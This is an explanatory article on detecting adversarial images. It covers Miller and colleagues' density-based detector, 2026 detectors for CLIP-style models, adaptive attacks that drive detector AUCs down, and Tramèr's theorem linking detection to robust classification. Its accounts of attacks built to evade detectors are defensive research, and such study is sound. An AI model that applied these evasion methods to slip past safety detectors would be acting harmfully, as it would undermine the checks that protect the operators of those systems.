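Detectors look for traces that an attack leaves in the image, in the network's internal activations or in a series of queries. Several detectors published in 2026 catch nearly every attack that targets only the classifier. When attacks also target the detector, detectors that check one image at a time miss many of them, and some do worse than guessing.

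### Four ways to spot an attack

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier to detect known attacks. The developer attacks some clean images, runs both versions through the network, and trains the detector to tell their activations apart. Miller and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison of ten detectors in which this approach gave the best result among those reported with a false positive rate. The test used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that still changes the label. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 81% of these attacks but flagged 28% of clean images. Its inventors reported that training on some attacks did not prepare it well for others.

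Other detectors learn only what clean inputs look like and flag anything unusual. They may measure how far an input's activations are from those of clean images, or estimate how probable the activations are. These detectors need no attacked examples, so in principle new attacks are no harder to detect than old ones, but the detector has to measure something that attacks change. One early detector used principal components, the main directions in which clean images vary. It worked on MNIST but was essentially unable to detect attacks on CIFAR-10.

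Cleaning an input can also expose an attack. Blurring a photograph slightly may stop an adversarial perturbation from working, while an unattacked photograph usually keeps its label. A detector can flag any image whose label changes. It can also compare the predictions of an ordinary network and a robust one. However, cleaning may make the classifier less accurate. One defence rebuilt its input with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and lowered accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

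An operator can also look for attacks by monitoring queries over time, because attackers who lack the model's weights often have to send many. An early method for copying a model used random inputs as queries. Miller and colleagues point out that random inputs are extreme outliers for every class, so a service should be able to detect them even if the attacker spreads them over many accounts. Later methods use small variations on real images, which are less conspicuous.

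### One detector, step by step

In 2017, Miller and colleagues proposed a detector based on a statistical model of clean inputs. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 5 until the network outputs "3". The change is small, so the image still resembles other 5s. Its activations should therefore be less typical of a 3, and more typical of a 5, than those of a clean 3.

Before deployment, the developer runs the training images through the network and records the activations *z* in one of its inner layers. For each class *c*, the developer fits a probability density *f*(*z* | *c*), which measures how common such activations are among clean images of that class. The detector then checks each new image as follows:

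1. Take the label that the network outputs, here "3".
2. Calculate the density of the image's activations under every other class, and pick the class with the highest density as the suspected original, here "5".
3. Rescale the densities for "3" and "5" so that they add up to 1. Call the results P₃ and P₅.
4. Rescale the network's own probabilities for the two labels in the same way. Call them Q₃ and Q₅.
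5. Calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold:

D = P₃ ln(P₃/Q₃) + P₅ ln(P₅/Q₅).

Some invented numbers show how the statistic behaves:

| Image labelled "3" | P₃, P₅ (densities) | Q₃, Q₅ (network) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked 5, network confident | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.01 | 3.19 |
| Attacked 5, network unsure | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.26 |
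| Clean 3 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Clean but ambiguous digit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.02 |

The detector flags an input when the network predicts one class with high confidence but the densities favour the other. It doesn't flag a badly written digit, because the digit is ambiguous under both the densities and the network. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary is harder to detect, because the network's confidence is low there.

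The formula uses only the ratio of the two densities, so D doesn't change if an image's activations become a thousand times less common under both classes. An image that resembles nothing in the training set can therefore pass, as long as the ratio matches the network's answer.

Miller and colleagues improved the basic version by calculating D in several layers and keeping the highest value. They also averaged over all the possible original classes instead of picking one, and gave more weight to mistakes that the network rarely makes on clean images. Their final version models every pair of features in a layer separately, because an attack may disturb only a few. A layer with 400 features has 79,800 pairs. The final version gives more weight to pairs with a large influence on the next layer.

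These are the results on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Earlier density model, assigned class only | 0.827 |
| Basic version, two classes | 0.829 |
| Highest value over several layers | 0.876 |
| With averaging and weighting | 0.924 |
| Final version, with feature pairs | 0.927 |

AUC is the area under the curve of true against false positives. Comparing two classes, the central idea, added almost nothing in this test, and most of the gain came from the refinements. The comparison helped much more on MNIST when the test included clean images with random noise that the detector had not seen before, raising the AUC from 0.78 with the assigned class only to 0.92 with both classes.

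On CIFAR-10, the final version of the detector caught 81% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. It also flagged 12% of clean images, less than half the false positive rate of the best earlier detector. Some of these false positives were useful, since the detector flagged 19% of the clean images that the network misclassified.

### An attack that a speck count can find

A detector can look good because the attack is crude. Miller and colleagues showed this with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. Their MNIST version turned a small share of the pixels from dark to white, producing speckled digits that they found ambiguous even to people.

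A handwritten digit in MNIST is usually one connected white shape on a black background, and the attack leaves isolated white specks around it. Miller and colleagues wrote a detector that only counts separate white regions, treating two white pixels as connected if they touch at a side or corner. It uses no neural network and no training, and its AUC was 0.97. Counting white pixels gave 0.95. The version of their main detector with averaging and weighting had an AUC of 0.94, and only the final version did better than the region count, at 0.99.

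An AUC of 0.97 on this attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well. Counting specks would reveal little if an attacker changed every pixel slightly, and it makes no sense for colour photographs. Miller and colleagues found the same attack much harder to detect on CIFAR-10 with each of the three methods they compared.

### What a fair test needs

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *Learning to Verify* (2026) tests a detector thoroughly enough to show why AUC alone is a poor measure of a detector's performance. They keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to give the original labels to images attacked to fool both networks. At test time, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. In effect, it measures disagreement between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

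A test should state the false positive rate, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject a third of clean images. On photographs of street numbers, the verifier had an AUC of 0.72 under an l2 attack, where guessing would give 0.5. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it caught only 2.4% of attacks, about half as many as flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught. Even a 5% false positive rate can be far too high where attacks are rare.

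The test attacks should also **differ substantially from the training attacks**. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier with projected gradient descent and tested it with two further l-infinity attacks at the same budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, it caught 38.8% of the projected gradient descent attacks and 38.6% and 39.0% of the other two. The three attacks are evidently so similar that the extra two add little. An l2 attack with a budget of 3, six times the usual 0.5, differed much more. The verifier caught 2.7% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 62% on STL-10, another set of photographs.

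Many early detectors failed once attackers took them into account, so a fair test also needs **adaptive evaluation**. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector through its own score and kept only images that changed the classifier's label within the budget, so that failed attacks would not count as successes for the detector. Four older scores, based on confidence or internal activations, let through 98% to 100% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. The verifier let through 57% after training on attacks aimed at it, and 99.8% without that training. It caught more attacks without the "activation signatures" in the paper's subtitle.

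**Robust accuracy with detection** combines these figures. The CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93% of clean images correctly. If attackers can change the label of nearly all of these and get 57% of them past the verifier, the defence holds for about 40% of all images. Excluding clean images that the verifier rejects by mistake lowers this to about 38%. Each attack aimed for only one wrong label, so trying the others would probably lower the figure further. Without a detector, a small network that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained adversarially with early stopping was 53.1% accurate under attack at the same budget. The comparison is rough, but it makes the detector look weaker than its AUC of 0.79 does. A theorem by Tramèr linking detection to classification makes this result less surprising.

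### What if the attacker doesn't know about the detector?

Miller and colleagues reply that adaptive evaluation may assume too much, since an attacker may not know the detector. Their 2019 survey also describes attack and defence as a game that favours the side that moves second. An attacker who has studied a detector can defeat it, but the defender can presumably change the detector after learning of the attack.

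This argument is reasonable when a company builds its own detector and reveals nothing about its alarms, because its attackers may well have never studied the detector. It is weaker for published detectors, which anyone can download, and for services that tell users when they have rejected an image.

In 2017, Miller and colleagues also tested their final detector against an attacker who knew everything about it. The attack went through the image one colour value at a time, kept each change that helped it fool the classifier or evade the detector, and penalised large perturbations. With a false positive rate of 14%, at most about 25% of attempts both changed the label and escaped detection, compared with 19% for the unaware attacker at a slightly lower false positive rate. Miller and colleagues call the increase modest.

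This measure is close to robust accuracy with detection, but it leaves out clean images that the system gets wrong or rejects. The classifier was 89.5% accurate, so including those images would give roughly 58%. That is better than the verifier's 38%, but the attacks were very different. Changing one value at a time in fixed steps is a weak way to search thousands of values, and a better search could only raise the attacker's 25%.

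### Are larger perturbations easier to detect?

Miller and colleagues found that stronger attacks can be easier to detect. At the weakest setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, their detector had a poor AUC of 0.71, but the attack changed the label only 31% of the time. Stronger settings succeeded more often and were easier to detect. The saliency map attack on MNIST followed the same pattern, with an AUC above 0.98 once the attack changed 5% or more of the pixels on average. The fast gradient sign method showed no clear trend.

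Their result concerns the size of the perturbation that the attacker uses. A larger budget does not necessarily help the defender, because an attacker can leave part of it unused, and one who knows the detector can use the larger budget to evade it. In the white-box test by Miller and colleagues, the attacker did best with an average l2 distance of about 2.9, and the verifier did far worse on CIFAR-10 against the l2 budget of 3 than against the smaller l-infinity changes.

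### How good are the detectors of 2026?

Much of the recent work protects vision-language models such as CLIP. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an image's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to compare images and text, is from the embeddings of randomly chosen clean images. One version averages the distances to the ten nearest clean embeddings. Another estimates local dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

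Both versions were almost perfect with CLIP in many ordinary tests. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that attacked embeddings are on average further from clean ones. However, the proof assumes that the attacker pushes embeddings as far as possible from the clean distribution, which an attacker who knows about the detector has no reason to do.

When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker also lower the detector's score, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour version on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, fell from 0.9999 to 0.68. With a different CLIP model, the AUC of the local-dimension version fell from 0.99 to 0.32, which means the detector tended to rate attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Results were better on the COCO dataset, where the local-dimension version still had an AUC of 0.93 with one model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as robust,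 but that description fits only some of these combinations of version, model and dataset.

Some of their adaptive attacks were easier to detect than the ordinary ones. For one model and attack, the detector's AUC rose from 0.74 on the ordinary version to 0.90 on the adaptive one. The detector's settings differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the rise. But an attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so such a rise suggests the adaptive attack was poorly tuned.

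*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and similar subjects. The detector condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as attacked or clean.

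They trained this network on projected gradient descent attacks and tested it on four others, with AUCs from 0.90 to 0.998. One of the four bends the image instead of adding to its pixel values, so this is a better test of unfamiliar attacks than three l-infinity methods. The bending attack's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.97.

When the attacks took the detector into account, its AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.86. Those attacks may not have been very strong. Under one of them, an older detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts distances for how clean activations normally vary, still had an AUC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far reduced the AUC of a simplified version of that older detector to 0.006 on an ordinary image classifier. The models differ, but the gap is so large that the newer detector's score seems provisional.

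A detector that reads a classifier's internal activations may also stop working when developers replace the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved detectors from one network to another. Without adjustment, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.30. Adapting the new network's activations to the old detector raised this to 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch. This method requires running the old network alongside the new one. Despite its AUC of 0.88, the adapted detector was right only 71% of the time at its fixed threshold.

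The GraphRectify attacks all targeted the detector too, but the AUC was higher under a 100-step attack (0.91) than under a single gradient step (0.84), even though more steps should make it easier to evade a detector. The attacks also tried to raise the classifier's loss, which has no upper limit, so the longer attack may have made the classifier more wrong at the expense of evading the detector.

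*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a detector that rewrites a vision-language model's activations in terms of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the 256 features that respond most to known attacks and flags images that activate many of them. On datasets not used to choose the features, precision and recall were mostly above 90%. Half the test images were attacked, so precision (the share of flagged images that were actually attacked) would be far lower where attacks are rare. The false positive rate may also differ from the intended 2%, because the threshold was based on only 100 clean images and so depended on the two or three most unusual ones.

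### Testing a batch instead of an image

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) tests whether a batch of recent queries differs from a reference set of clean images. It compares how widely the activations spread and how much each image's activations vary when random noise is added to the image. To set the threshold, it mixes the queries with the reference images, splits the mixture at random many times, and records how much the two parts differ by chance. If the queries are clean and come from the same source as the reference images, the false alarm rate is at most 5% per batch, or about one false alarm per 1,000 images for batches of 50.

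The test detected every attack when given ten attacked CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 4/255. When the attacker tried to evade it, the detection rate was 82% with ten images and 99.8% with 20. With the measure of spread alone, evasion cut the rate for ten images from 100% to 19%, so combining the two measures made the test much harder to evade.

The test becomes much weaker as the share of clean images in a batch rises. It detected 90% of batches of 50 when 60% of the images were clean, but 35% when 80% were clean. It therefore suits a service that can group queries by account, since one attacker's queries then fill the batch. A rare attack among ordinary queries would probably go undetected. The test also doesn't identify which images in a batch are attacked.

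These are the main results side by side, with the unaware and aware attackers tested on the same model type and dataset in each row:

| Detector and test | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, attacker aware | Caught, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, Flickr30k | 0.9999 | 0.68 | – |
| Local dimension, Flickr30k | 0.99 | 0.32 | – |
| Response profile, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | – |
| Adapted graph detector, average of three datasets | – | 0.88 | – |
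| Verifier, CIFAR-10, l-infinity | – | 0.79 | 39% at 5% false positives |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10, l2 | – | 0.65 | 3% at 5% false positives |
| Batches of ten, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 82% at 5% false alarms per batch |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, budgets and attacks differ. The verifier has a lower AUC than the graph detector, but its test shows more clearly how well it would work for an operator.

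### Do detectors of natural shifts catch attacks?

Developers have also built detectors for inputs that differ naturally from the training data, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar object. The simplest detector rejects an image when the highest probability the network assigns to any class is low. Others use the scores for all classes, or check how well the image fits each written label.

These detectors catch some attacks, but their performance varies widely. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the highest-probability check on several CLIP-style models. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its AUC reached 0.9998, and with one model it beat their own detector on four of the five attacks. On STL-10, its AUC fell as low as 0.58. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a similar spread for Maximum Concept Matching, a check designed for CLIP. Under the same type of attack on the same model,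 its AUC was 0.96 on STL-10 and 0.41 on CIFAR-100.

These checks rely on the uncertainty that a natural shift often causes in a network, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the network confident. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks at the highest-probability check and at an energy score, which combines all the network's scores, more than 99% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images got through both.

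Tuning a detector on attacked images does not necessarily make it effective. OpenMax, a method for recognising unknown classes, compares an image's activations with the average for its assigned class. Miller and colleagues tuned it with 137 attacked images, but it still performed worst of three detectors against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10.

Conversely, detectors built for attacks can react to natural shifts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks for any difference from the clean reference images, so a harmless change can set it off. If a road camera's reference images all show dry weather, the test could flag the first foggy morning as an attack.

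## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly?

Tramèr proved in 2021 that any advantage of detecting adversarial examples over classifying them correctly is limited. Many researchers had expected an altered image to be easier to detect than to classify, just as a spell checker can flag "bsll" without knowing whether the writer meant "ball", "bell", "bill" or "bull". But anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a certain size can turn it into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to half that size. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. The result lets researchers compare claims about detectors with the much better tested results for classifiers.

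### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let *x* be a clean image with correct label *y*, and let *d* be the distance that defines the budget ε. A detector is robust on *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Given an input x̂ that someone may have altered, Tramèr's classifier follows these steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
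2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on *x*, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of *x*. If the detector rejects x̂, there is always an accepted input for the search to find, because the clean image *x* is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

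The search might come across a different accepted input, x′, first. To show that its label is also correct, the proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of the clean image, where the detector never accepts a wrong label.

A single pixel shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and the pixel's original value is 120. An attacker limited to four steps can raise it to 124. Searching four steps in either direction from there covers 120 to 128, all within eight steps of the original. If the attacker could raise the value to 128, a search wide enough to include the original would also reach 136, where the detector might accept a wrong label.

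The theorem implies that if a detector has 75% robust accuracy with detection at ε on a test set, it can be turned into a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at ε/2. The classifier's clean accuracy is no lower than the detector's, because it keeps every label the detector gives and adds one only where the detector gives none.

Proofs that limit classifiers therefore also limit detectors. For some artificial tasks, researchers have shown that every accurate classifier must have at least a certain error rate under attacks of size ε. Any equally accurate detector must then have at least that error rate under attacks of size 2ε. The paper has ε/2 here, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem supports only 2ε.

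### The same factor of two in error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines, follow a similar rule. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can then detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver knows there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works for one flipped bit, since 001 is closer to 000 than to 111, but two flips can produce 011, which the receiver would wrongly correct to 111.

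In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the valid messages and the perturbation is the noise. If a detector catches every change up to ε, images of different classes must be far enough apart that, after a change of ε/2, searching around the changed image still recovers the right label. A receiver can compare what it gets with a list of valid messages, but an image detector can only check one input at a time. The classifier therefore has to try nearby images until the detector accepts one, which makes it very slow.

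### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also shows the reverse, building a detector for attacks of size ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label.

Suppose this detector accepted an altered image *x̂* with a wrong label. Every input within ε/2 of *x̂* would then have that wrong label. But the classifier is robust on the clean image *x*, so every input within ε/2 of *x* has the correct label. The point halfway between *x* and *x̂* is within ε/2 of both, so it would have both labels, which is impossible.

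This proof requires a point halfway between the clean input and the altered one. Such a point always exists under the l-infinity and l2 distances, but not under some other measures, although the theorem is stated for any metric. For example, if the distance is the number of changed pixels and an attacker changes three, an intermediate image has one or two of those changes, so it is one pixel away from one of the two images and two pixels away from the other.

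The detector built this way also loses clean accuracy. It rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy only equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 79% accurate under attacks of 4/255. The resulting detector would score 79% at 8/255, well above the 66.6% that the best classifier of 2021 reached at that budget without rejecting anything. But it would also reject or mislabel about 21% of clean images, far too many for a service that attackers rarely target. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove a related trade-off for problems with two classes, where increasing robustness lowers performance on inputs that haven't been attacked, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

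*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) had already used rejection of inputs near the boundary as a baseline, with an adversarially trained classifier. Developers can approximate the search for a nearby input with another label by using projected gradient descent, which is fast but may miss such an input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) used this approximation with a search radius of about 1.4 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 56.7%, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence inputs.

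Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, report less consistent results for the same approach. Their adversarially trained network was 44.8% accurate under AutoAttack without rejection. When it rejected inputs near the decision boundary, its accuracy was 63.4% in one experiment and 45.8% in another, both under attacks designed to evade the rejection rule. The gain is about 19 points or 1 point, depending on which figure is right.

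### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most of their inventors had not reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong, the share that the detector flags by mistake, and the share of attacks that the detector misses. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts twice for an image that causes two kinds of error. It requires error rates, so it does not work for a detector with only a published AUC.

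For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known classifier at half the detector's budget. One of the 12, by Miller and colleagues, compares how typical an image's activations are of two classes. Tramèr credits it with 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 2.9. The theorem then implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%.

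The 75% seems to leave out errors on clean images. Subtracting the detector's 14% false positive rate and the classifier's 10.5% error rate gives 50.5%, still 20 points above the best classifier.

Another case is a 2021 detector by Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, from *A general framework for detecting anomalous inputs to DNN classifiers*. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 4, the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong, and the detector missed up to 19% of attacks and flagged up to 20% of clean images. The estimate is

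100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%.

This implies 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had used attacks that took the detector into account, so adaptive evaluation alone does not guarantee a plausible result. Their MNIST test is suspicious even without the theorem, because the budget of 8.9 was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

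Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test them were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak attacks are the more likely explanation. Most of the tests used only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The abstract describes all 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the best known, but the margins vary widely, and for three of the detectors they were only two, four and seven points. The claims for the two detectors that passed the check could still be wrong, because a weak attack can also produce a believable number. Palumbo and colleagues cite the 79% at 4/255 as a "theoretical upper bound" for their system. That system scores 73.9% at 8/255 by combining rejection with training on the test images. But 79% was only the best result of 2021, and scoring below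 it is weak evidence that the attacks were strong enough.

Claims for recent, thoroughly tested detectors are more modest. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested in 2026 is robust on about 38% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of up to 8/255. The theorem then implies a classifier with about 38% robust accuracy at 4/255, less than half of what adversarial training had achieved by 2021.

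### Would today's classifiers change the verdicts?

Tramèr's comparison uses classifiers from 2021 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. Few later records use the half budgets in the comparison, but they still bound the best known accuracy at those budgets, because a network's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. A network that is 71.0% accurate at 4/255 is at least that accurate at 1/255, and if 71.0% is the record at 4/255, no known network does better at 5/255.

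| Detector's test | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best classifier since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, l2 budget 1 | 67% | 54% | at least 70.4% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 68% | 55% | at least 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 | 76% | 30% | at most 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75.0% |

The first two claims would no longer be records. The first was made for feature squeezing, a 2018 detector by Xu, Evans and Qi, so that detector no longer counts among the 12. The second was made for a detector that was also claimed to reach 96% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. That figure still looks implausible, because the record network of 2025 labels only 95.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

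Newer classifiers may also have overtaken the three detectors with margins of seven points or less. The conclusions about the other eight probably still hold, because the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 rose by about eight points between 2021 and 2025, while most of those eight margins were above 20 points.

The network behind the ImageNet figures, from Wang and colleagues' 2024 work, was trained on more than a billion captioned images. The theorem produces a classifier that needs no more data than the detector did, so reaching 68% with only ImageNet's 1.3 million training images might still be remarkable.

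### Do guaranteed methods show the same factor of two?

Weak attacks cannot inflate certified results, so these allow a more reliable comparison. Tramèr compared a certified detector from *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) with a certified classifier that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a year earlier. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both limits were doubled, to 16/255 and 8/255, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%.

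These results are consistent with the idea that a reject option about doubles the perturbation budget a model can withstand, but they are only two comparisons between one detector and one classifier. The theorem also tells us less about certified methods, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted perturbation. A slow classifier with better guarantees than the known ones would therefore not be surprising.

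Certified detectors have since improved. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave a network several reject outputs instead of one and report that this raised guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%. A gain that large would close the small gap between the two earlier methods and might put detection slightly ahead.

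The reverse construction is too slow for a real-time detector. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) replaces its search with a bound on how quickly a network's scores can change. If an attack of size ε pushes an image across a decision boundary, it cannot push it far past, so the winning score can exceed the runner-up by only a limited amount. The detector rejects every input whose lead is that small. With a valid bound for the whole network, it catches every successful attack of size up to ε. Ordinary networks have no useful bound of this kind, so the detector estimates one for each input, and the guarantee covers only some of the attacks it catches.

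The detector has a high rate of false alarms. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with an l2 budget of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of clean images. When the network was adversarially trained, the detector flagged 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacks, so at most 67.8% of clean images received an answer. At the same budget, the best classifier from Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 work correctly classifies 84.9% of images under attack and rejects none.

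The detector does much better against attacks with tiny budgets. With a vision transformer and a budget of 0.1, it caught every attack in the test and flagged only 3.6% of clean images. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, that budget changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

### Does it matter that the classifier is so slow?

In a search within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which makes about 10^2,931 candidates, too many for any computer to try. A gradient search might often find an input the detector accepts quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. If it found one and the label was wrong, that input would be an attack within ε that the detector misses.

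The theorem therefore leaves open whether detection is easier for a system with limited computing time. Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier with record robustness would be surprising, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data, not computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is getting that robustness to generalize to new images.

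Later work weakens this argument somewhat, because the gains from training on generated images show that computation can partly make up for a lack of photographs. But that computation was done during training, while the classifier in the theorem does its extra work on each image it receives. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined test-time defences and found none that was significantly better than a good fixed network. This supports Tramèr's scepticism, although those defences had far less than unlimited time.

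### Attacks that the distance does not describe

The first proof fails if the measure of an attack's size violates the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a patch attack, such as a sticker, by the number of pixels in one connected area. Suppose an attacker changes 25 pixels in the top left corner of an image, and the classifier's search then changes 25 pixels in the bottom right. The 50 changed pixels are in two separate places, so they are not a single patch. A detector that withstands any single patch of 50 pixels might still accept this image with a wrong label. Tramèr leaves open whether some other version of the theorem covers patches.

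Outside the theorem's assumptions, a reject option can help by much more than a factor of two. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can change a network's internal features by any amount, but only in a random direction. They prove that a classifier without a reject option always has at least one class for which this attacker succeeds almost half the time, however far apart the classes are. A classifier with a reject option can give the label of the nearest training example if that example is close enough, and reject the input otherwise. If the classes are well separated and there are many features, this method defeats nearly all such attacks.

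That does not contradict the theorem, because the attack has no maximum size to halve. The defender also doesn't know which direction the attacker was given, so searching around the altered features would reach points the attacker could not.

### An attack that exists but that nobody can find

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector is robust on an image only if no successful perturbation exists within the budget. A detector may therefore catch 95% of the attacks it meets and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Miller and colleagues object to assuming that attackers know the detector, and the theorem doesn't address this objection. The comparison with 14 detectors shows that their published figures are poor estimates of worst-case accuracy, but not that the detectors failed against the attacks in those papers.

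The definition also does not account for how hard a successful perturbation is to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct a task in which each input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can practically produce. The classifier rejects any input with an invalid signature. An attacker who alters the input would have to forge a new signature, which is possible with unlimited computing time but not in practice. This detector is not robust by Tramèr's definition, because the forgeries exist.

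The first theorem doesn't help here either, because an exhaustive search around a rejected input would find forgeries, some of them with wrong labels. Cryptography can also help a classifier that must always answer. Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which such a classifier is almost never wrong against attackers with limited computing power, while attackers with unlimited power make its answers meaningless. These examples therefore don't show that detection is easier than classification against realistic attackers.

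### What if rejecting a slightly altered image is also an error?

Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting a clean image as an error, but not rejecting an altered one, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that a system can therefore score well by rejecting slightly altered images. An earlier method had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% on MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.4, and it rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of test images, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. A little sensor noise doesn't necessarily cause such a rejection, but an attacker who wants to disrupt the service could.

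Chen and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than a chosen fraction α of the budget. For problems with two classes, they analyse a detector that rejects everything within δε of a classifier's decision boundary. Its error rate is at most the classifier's own error rate under attacks of size

max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

The best choice of δ makes the two terms equal, which gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and an attack size of (1 + α)ε/2. With α = 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two, so the detector at a budget of 8/255 does at least as well as the classifier at 4/255. With α = 1/2, changes of up to half the budget must receive a label, and the classifier's budget in this comparison rises to 6/255. With α = 1, every rejection within the budget is an error, and the detector has no advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that no better general bound is possible.

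A login system gets the full factor of two if it can ask for a second password after any suspicious change, but a car gets less because it must still read slightly dirty signs.

### Is there a fast way to convert one into the other?

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove an equivalence between detection and what they call mitigation, in which the defender computes a new answer after seeing the input. The proof needs no exhaustive search and no limit on the size of the change. To build a detector, they run the mitigator and raise an alarm if its answer differs from the original model's. If the model is wrong and the mitigator is right, their answers must differ, so the detector catches the error.

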